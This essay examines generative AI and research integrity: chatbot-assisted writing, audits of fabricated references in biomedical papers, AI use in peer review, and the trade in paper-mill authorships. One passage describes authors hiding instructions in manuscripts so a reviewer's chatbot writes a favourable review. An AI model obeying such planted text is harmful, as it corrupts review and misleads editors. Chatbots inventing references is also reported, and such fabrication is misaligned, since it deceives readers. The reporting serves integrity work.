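These percentages count any detectable help. The astronomy figure includes an author who ran one section through a chatbot to fix the grammar. In the biomedical papers, 68% of discussion passages showed signs of a chatbot, compared with 32% of methods passages of equal length. The share for 2025 was 37% in mainly English-speaking countries and 72% elsewhere. This suggests that much of the use is help with English.

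The Korean results complicate that explanation because those abstracts are not in English. The study also found that light polishing alone could not produce the observed vocabulary, although it tested this with only one prompt and one model.

### References to papers that do not exist

Larrouqué's interview with Rochefort opens with a *Le Monde* report of 13 May 2026, whose author Larrouqué does not name. According to Larrouqué's summary, the rate of erroneous citations in medical publications had risen more than twelvefold since 2023, and some 3,000 articles were affected. The numbers match those in a research letter that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues had published in *The Lancet* a few days earlier, so the letter is almost certainly the source.

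Topaz's team checked open-access papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Software extracted about 126 million references from 2.5 million papers and kept the 97.1 million that carried a PubMed identifier, the number that PubMed gives to each article.
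2. It looked up each identifier and compared the title on record with the title in the reference.
3. Mismatches went through several filters to remove false alarms, such as shortened titles.
4. The software searched four databases for whatever was left. If the cited paper turned up under another identifier, the team counted an ordinary error. If it turned up nowhere, they counted a fabricated reference.

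The researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The twelvefold figure refers to the rate of fabricated references, which rose from 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. "Erroneous citations" is too broad a description, because earlier reviews found errors of some kind in about a quarter of the references in medical journals.

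The software's precision was 91%, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged were false alarms. The fabricated references it missed probably matter more. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) notes that the team excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier. A nonexistent paper has no identifier of its own, so the check could catch an invented reference only if it carried a wrong one. The true number of fabricated references could be much higher.

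Most of the affected papers, 2,564 of them, had only one or two fabricated references. At the other extreme, 18 of the 30 references checked in a 2025 paper on a urological surgery technique were invented. Each invented reference fitted the narrow topic and named real urologists. Review articles, which summarise other research and often inform treatment guidelines, had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers. When the team checked, 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted, Topaz told 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI creating a crisis in biomedical research?").

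The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first popular chatbots would have reached print. Topaz told the same interviewer that the study establishes the problem but not its cause, and that paper mills and changes in what the archive indexes may have contributed. Still, it is hard to think of a cause other than chatbots that would produce so many well-formatted references to works that don't exist.

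At the end of 2025, nearly nine in ten papers in the same archive showed signs of chatbot help. A few weeks later, the audit found an invented reference in fewer than four papers in a thousand. Even if it missed nine out of ten such papers, most papers written with a chatbot would contain no invented references. Larousserie was right that the harm was coming, but these figures do not support treating chatbot use as a sign of fraud.

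### Who answers for the text

Cabanac told Retraction Watch in 2023 that he is not a native English speaker and sometimes uses the translation program DeepL, then checks the result and corrects the mistakes. He finds it unacceptable to use a chatbot to produce something the researchers never had in mind, such as data, or references to works they have not read. That standard is sensible, but the *Physica Scripta* paper is hard to judge by it, because the paper broke a disclosure rule yet may not contain anything invented.

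It is also easy to misuse a chatbot by accident. Topaz began his study after using one to polish a commentary of his own. He knew that chatbots invent references, so he checked all of those in the commentary, but the journal's editor queried one that turned out not to exist.

The CNRS set out its position in *When AI threatens the very foundations of scientific knowledge*, which LaLIST, its documentation institute's news site, featured on 8 September 2026. Lucienne Letellier, of the CNRS's integrity office, says authors are entirely responsible for their manuscript, including any part that an AI tool produced. Claudine Pique, who heads the office, says the problem is failing to declare AI use, not the use itself, and she wants declarations to be as detailed as possible. Her office has already received several reports of undeclared use.

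Letellier's rule seems the more useful of the two. It covers an invented reference whether or not the authors declared that they used a chatbot, and nobody has to prove who wrote a sentence. Readers learn little from a bare statement that the authors used AI when most authors do, though the detail Pique asks for would show them which parts to check.

Disclosure can also disadvantage authors. In one comment under Retraction Watch's 2023 article, a reader pointed out that publishers sell editing services without asking authors to declare them. In another, a reader feared that reviewers would hold a declaration against authors who are not native speakers. That worry is reasonable and a good reason to exempt simple language correction, but authors should still disclose when a chatbot supplied the references or the argument.

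*The Lancet* combines the two rules. Sabine Kleinert, who is responsible for research integrity at its group of journals, told 林 (2026), in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, that the journals reject manuscripts with invented references or improper, undeclared AI use, even after accepting them. She conceded that existing tools cannot reliably detect the most realistic invented references. The CNRS now offers researchers BibCheck, a program developed with Cabanac's help. It checks a paper's bibliography for retracted and possibly non-existent works before submission. A check for non-existent works alone would have found no problem in the paper Bishop reviewed, because the works it cited were real.

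Text written entirely by an AI can be more reliable than most papers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's November 2026 post *...and the proof is checked in Lean*.

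The checking program, Lean, accepts a step only if it follows from what came before, so it makes no difference who or what wrote it. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. No comparable check exists for a clinical trial, where readers have to trust that the patients existed. OpenAI also disclosed the authorship, so readers didn't have to infer it from a button label accidentally copied from a chatbot.

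### Reviewers use chatbots too

Rochefort told Larrouqué that reviewers short of time are turning to AI. The best measurements of this come from computer science, where conferences review full papers and often count for as much as journals. Computer scientists probably use chatbots more than most researchers do, so the figures may not apply to medicine or history.

At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, at least 15.8% of the reviews in 2024 involved AI, according to research cited in *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026). Those reviews tended to give higher scores and improved the chances of borderline papers. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that the detection program Pangram classed over 21% of 75,000 reviews for the 2026 conference as AI-generated. Only the first figure includes reviews that a person wrote with some AI help, so the growth is probably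 larger than the difference between the two figures. ICLR prohibited reviewers from generating reviews with AI.

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, tested whether the rules make a difference. They worked with ICML, another machine-learning conference, whose submissions grew from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. For part of the 2026 conference, they randomly assigned papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models altogether, while the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

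The choice of policy had almost no effect on acceptance rates, which were 27.0% under one policy and 26.5% under the other, or on average scores, which differed by 0.01. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted at least one forbidden use. Fewer than one in ten eligible people took part, and rule-breakers may have been less willing to answer.

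The detector Pangram classed only 52.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, and 37.0% under the looser policy. Under-reporting by reviewers, detector errors or both could explain the gap between these results and the 22.5% who admitted using AI. Kim and colleagues cite tests of five detectors on about 50,000 reviews, in which the programs often labelled human reviews as AI-written because a chatbot had polished them. At a big conference, even a low error rate would mean hundreds of false accusations.

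The trial therefore provides little evidence about what happens when reviewers let AI judge papers for them, because neither policy allowed this and an unknown number of reviewers under both did it anyway. The trial does suggest that allowing reviewers to use AI for reading and polishing changes few decisions.

Some authors have tried to exploit reviewers' reliance on chatbots by hiding instructions in their manuscripts that ask for a favourable review. A human reader does not see these instructions, but a chatbot may follow them. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reported that some had appeared in published papers. The trick works only if a reviewer gives the manuscript to a chatbot and trusts its output, so both author and reviewer are at fault. ICML's organisers used the same method to detect chatbot use, hiding their own instructions in the manuscripts. They identified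 several hundred reviews whose writers had given papers to a language model against the rules, and rejected submissions by reviewers they found to have broken the rules.

Confidentiality is a separate objection, even if the review is excellent, because a reviewer who uploads a manuscript gives someone else's unpublished work to an outside company. Rochefort complained that AI systems absorb submissions this way without regard for copyright and before anyone has validated the content. ICML's looser policy allowed only tools that do not train on users' data and limit how long they keep it. The organisers admitted that this was an oversimplification, and compliance depends on each reviewer having the right subscription or settings.

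There is decent evidence that AI can improve reviews when it comments on a reviewer's work instead of replacing it. Kim and colleagues summarise a trial covering more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, in which some reviewers received automated feedback on their drafts. Of those reviewers, 27% revised their reviews, which became longer. Assessors who did not know which versions were revised found the revised ones more informative. At ICML, the looser policy also produced slightly longer reviews, and the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, rated them 0.08 points better on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The extra length explains part of this tiny gain.

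AI might help more by finding errors. In an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference, organisers planted a flaw in a paper, and only one of 79 human reviews identified it. GPT-4, a 2023 model far weaker than today's, could find some flaws of this kind. Oransky's complaint that publishers oversell peer review also applies to human reviewers, and a ban on chatbots would not have prevented the other 78 reviews from missing the flaw.

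## Paper mills and the sale of authorship

On 6 May 2026, *Le Monde* published an article by Larousserie with a title meaning that fraud in scientific publishing is becoming commonplace, as people buy contributions to improve their CVs. Later that month, in his interview with Larrouqué, Rochefort said that paper mills sell clients a place among a paper's authors or write a text for them with AI, and that this market accounts for hundreds of thousands of publications. He quoted Larousserie's title in support and added that the article cites several studies, which he did not name. The studies below are separate evidence about the same trade, though Larousserie may have used some of them.

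### One advertisement

On 19 March 2024 a paper mill that apparently operates in Iraq advertised a paper about solar power and household batteries on the messaging app Telegram. Richardson, Hong and Abalkina (2026), in *BuyTheBy*, reproduce the message. It named the target journal, Springer's *Energy Systems*, gave the paper's status as "Revised" and listed these places:

- second author: $600
- third author: $500
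- fourth author: $400
- fifth author: booked
- sixth author: $350

At those prices, the four open places were worth $1,850.

Paper mills probably write manuscripts from templates, changing the technical terms from one paper to the next, and may invent data or reuse images, according to Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*. Richardson and colleagues warn that advertised topics are often imitated or plagiarised from published articles.

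The mill then sells the places on the author list. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an account by a journal's editor-in-chief, reports that the first and last places usually cost the most because they bring the most prestige, and that the price rises once a journal has accepted the paper. The solar paper had apparently been revised before the mill offered places on it, so the buyers would have been paying for credit on finished work.

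The mill then needs a journal to accept the paper. Some mills send the same manuscript to several journals and wait for one to accept it. Others corrupt peer review. Live Science's *Fake studies are slowing lifesaving medical research* describes invented reviewers, bribed editors and agents on editorial boards, and Richardson and colleagues cite a case in which an editor was offered $3,000 for every paper accepted from one mill. Special issues are particularly vulnerable because people outside the regular editorial board often edit them, according to George Washington University's *Paper mills*. After buying the publisher Hindawi, Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers and closed 19 journals within two years.

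The buyer gets a line on a CV, which can be worth far more than $600. Hervé Maisonneuve, a public health doctor, explains in *Les paper mills ou l'industrie des fausses publications* (Le Quotidien du Médecin) that young researchers in some countries are told they will get their doctorate once they have published three articles.

In September 2024, *Energy Systems* published a paper with exactly the advertised title, according to Retraction Watch's *Buying a first author slot can cost you anywhere from $56*. Springer Nature said it would investigate the cases in the dataset. The match is good evidence that the mill was offering places on a real submission, but it does not show which authors, if any, paid.

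### What a place costs

The solar advertisement is one of 18,710 that Richardson and colleagues collected from seven mills, dated from March 2020 to April 2026. Three mills advertised on Telegram, and the researchers exported their message histories. The other four used websites, which the researchers archived on one or more dates. The researchers extracted the prices with software and manual checks, and converted them to dollars.

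One Russian mill noticed that researchers were watching it and added 17,763 fake contracts to its site, with titles taken from published articles. The researchers recognised these contracts by their price of zero and a purchase button that did not work, and excluded them.

| Position on an article | Places priced | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 4,206 | $788 | $57 | $5,631 |
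| Second | 4,376 | $676 | $54 | $5,068 |
| Third | 4,397 | $570 | $48 | $4,505 |
| Fourth | 2,995 | $560 | $42 | $3,379 |
| Fifth | 1,618 | $420 | $36 | $1,800 |

In *A scientific paper will cost you around $800*, Richardson (2026) calculates from median prices that all five places on a paper would cost about $3,000. But the Indian mill charged no more than $200 for a place on an article, while the Russian mill charged up to $5,631. Richardson attributes much of the difference to what customers in each country earn.

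The $800 in his title is not a worldwide price, because the Russian and Ukrainian mills account for about three quarters of the priced places in the dataset and the medians mostly reflect what those two charge. The dataset includes no mills from China or Iran, which Richardson described to Retraction Watch as "huge players". The researchers chose sources partly because they were easy to process, and left out advertisements in images and videos. They recorded asking prices, so the data don't show how many places were sold.

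In *Opening Pandora's box*, Abalkina, Kunešová and colleagues (2026) looked for the advertised papers. Richardson reports that they gathered more than 4,000 offers from over 200 social media channels and compared them with conference papers published by IEEE. They found 1,720 matches in 286 volumes of proceedings, including one volume where matches made up 23.5% of the papers, the highest share. The matched papers had more than 6,500 authors from 55 countries. This is probably the best evidence that the advertisements lead to publications. The count probably misses some papers, because mills often change a title after advertising it.

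### The cancer study

Rochefort told Larrouqué that, according to a recent study, 10% of cancer papers come from paper mills. That overstates the study, in which Scancar and colleagues found that about 10% of cancer papers resemble known mill papers in their titles and abstracts.

The researchers started with 2,202 retracted cancer papers that the Retraction Watch database labels as mill products, and added the same number of papers they presumed genuine. These controls came from leading journals and from places with few or no recorded mill retractions, such as Norway and Taiwan. The team used most of the papers to train BERT, a language model that can learn to sort texts into categories. It scores each sentence of a title and abstract and uses the average to determine whether to flag the paper.

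The model correctly flagged 87% of the mill papers and wrongly flagged 4% of the controls in a test on 551 papers held back for that purpose. In a second test, the suspect papers came from lists compiled by specialists in manipulated images. The model again flagged 87% of them, and wrongly flagged 1% of the controls.

The researchers then ran it on 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. It flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%. The share flagged each year rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. In the highest-impact journals, it passed 10% in 2022.

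Holzwarth's formula for the share of chatbot-assisted papers also works for mill papers. The true share of mill papers is (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*), where *q* is the share of all papers flagged, *s* is the share of mill papers that the model catches and *f* is the share of genuine papers that it wrongly flags. With *s* at 87%, the true share is about 7% if *f* is 4%, and about 10% if *f* is 1%. If *f* were close to 10%, false alarms alone could account for every flagged paper. Scancar and colleagues estimate that around 30% of flagged papers would be false alarms if the true share were 10%.

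The real value of *f* may well be higher than in the tests, because a paper in *Cell* or from a Norwegian university is probably easier to distinguish from a paper mill's product than an ordinary honest paper. Only 101 of the 2,202 controls in the first set came from Chinese institutions, and all 101 appeared in four leading journals. Yet the model flagged 36% of all Chinese cancer papers, compared with 2% of American ones.

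The researchers reply that 90% of the mill papers the model missed were Chinese, which doesn't suggest that it flags Chinese papers too readily. This is weak evidence, because most of the misses would be Chinese whether or not the model was biased. China accounted for 47% of the test papers, and half of the test papers were controls, mostly from elsewhere, so nearly all the mill papers must have been Chinese. The model also flagged 72% of 873 papers in which earlier studies had found wrong genetic sequences or doubtful cell lines. This is better evidence in its favour, because the model did not have that information, but honest researchers make such errors too.

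Rochefort's figure of 10% could still be right, but a flagged paper may be honest work that a mill copied, or the model may have flagged it by mistake. Three journals are testing the model on new submissions, and they reject a paper only after people have found serious problems with it.

### What generative AI changes

Paper mills are older than ChatGPT. A 2013 investigation cited by Richardson and colleagues found a Chinese firm selling authorship of papers for $1,600 to $26,300. The number of cancer papers that Scancar's model flagged peaked in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. Tortured phrases were already a sign of some mills' work.

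AI has made papers cheaper to produce. Mills used to employ people with doctorates to prepare them, according to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*. Now AI can write the papers and generate images and realistic data. A mill may not need to invent data, because many large health datasets are free to download. Rochefort described how easily someone could ask a chatbot for a series of papers based on correlations in such data.

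Something like this seems to have happened with NHANES, a large American survey of health and nutrition. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched for papers that use NHANES to link a single factor to a single health condition. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

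Real data can still produce false findings. By the usual standard, a result counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which means that chance alone would produce so strong a link less than 5% of the time. Anyone who tests hundreds of factors will therefore find some links that are not there. Suchak's team took 28 papers that each linked a single factor to depression and treated them as 28 tests in one study. They used a standard correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and requires the *i*-th to be no higher than

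0.05 × *i* / (28 × 3.93)

where 3.93 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/28. The thirteenth result, with a p-value of 0.002, passed because its limit was about 0.006. The fourteenth, at 0.008, failed, and so did the rest. The 15 that failed are not necessarily false, but the evidence for them is much weaker than each paper suggests. The correction may also be too lenient, since it leaves out any tests that researchers ran and did not publish.

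Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, looked for the same pattern in 36 health datasets. They extended the 2014 to 2022 publication trend and found nine datasets with far more papers than expected. The titles of those papers had also become increasingly similar. In 2025, researchers published 23,005 papers using the nine datasets, 11,577 more than projected. Some of the growth may be legitimate, because datasets add new material. The researchers also can't tell organised mills from individuals using a chatbot alone.

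Researchers who can produce a paper like this themselves have less reason to pay someone else to write it, but they may still pay to get it published. Brian Perron, a professor of social work who has written about the industry, told Retraction Watch that mills are probably using AI for the writing while still managing the publication process. Richardson told Times Higher Education, in *Price of a scientific article?* (2026), that generative AI has not reduced demand for mills' services. That is plausible, but his dataset would need sales figures to confirm it.

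### Checking identities and punishing buyers

Journals have begun to check authors who use Gmail or similar addresses and to ask for an ORCID number, which identifies individual researchers, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Les paper mills polluent la littérature*. These checks should catch some mills. Tanu.pro, one of Europe's largest, creates e-mail addresses for its submissions whose country codes often don't match the countries of the authors' institutions, as Abalkina and Kleiner report in *Patterns of Paper Mill Papers and Retraction Challenges*. Checks could also protect researchers whose names appear on papers they never wrote. Agence Science-Presse's *Fausses signatures de vrais chercheurs* (2026) describes recent cases in Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway.

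The drawback is that about a quarter of authors do not use an institutional address, and most of them are presumably honest. A bigger problem is that someone who buys a place on a paper is usually a real researcher and would pass the check. The solar advertisement suggests that it would be more useful to ask for an explanation whenever names are added after submission. Mills could respond by selling every place before they submit, but they would then have to find buyers for a paper that no journal had yet shown interest in.

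Richardson argues that penalties for taking part are light and rare. Scientific fraud is not a crime in most countries, though China's supreme court has told lower courts to crack down on paper mills. Springer Nature puts people it finds were involved on internal watchlists, which can limit their ability to publish and keep them from reviewing or editing.

Heavier penalties would probably deter some buyers, but they require good proof. The Russian mill copied the titles of real articles into its fake contracts, so anyone relying on matching titles alone could have wrongly accused the researchers who wrote them. Forged names can also lead to false accusations. An advertisement is a good reason to open an investigation, which should look at payments, correspondence and changes to the author list.

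Punishing only the buyers would also overlook the journals. The BMJ's *AI for detecting paper mill papers* (2026), an editorial about Scancar's study, points out that some journals may have little incentive to admit that they have published many fakes. In extracts posted by Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *BMJ*, the editorial suggests displaying each journal's retraction rate beside its impact figures. On its own, that rate would make a journal that retracts its bad papers look worse than one that ignores them.

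### Restricting data and changing what counts

PLOS and Frontiers no longer consider NHANES studies that include no additional research, according to Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*. Spick and colleagues want to go further, with controlled access to data and compulsory registration of each analysis in advance. Controlled access would slow honest work and may not be enough, because three of the nine datasets in which they found unusual growth already require an application, credentials or an institutional licence. Registration looks more promising because it would show how many links a team had planned to test, but someone would have to compare the plan with the paper.

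None of this removes the incentive to buy authorship. Oransky blamed the reliance on publication counts, and Rochefort sees some progress in "narrative CVs", in which researchers describe their work instead of just listing papers. But replacing publication counts with another count would give the mills something else to sell. The Indian mill in the dataset already offers patents, textbook authorship and a "national" award, and Richardson says patents count towards promotion in India.

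A university could start by dropping any rule that requires a fixed number of articles for a doctorate or a promotion, since such rules create customers for paper mills among people who may have no interest in research. Narrative CVs are harder to judge, and a chatbot can write one, so they would work better if hiring committees questioned shortlisted applicants about the papers they describe. Someone who had paid $400 to be fourth author of the solar paper might struggle to explain how the batteries were modelled.
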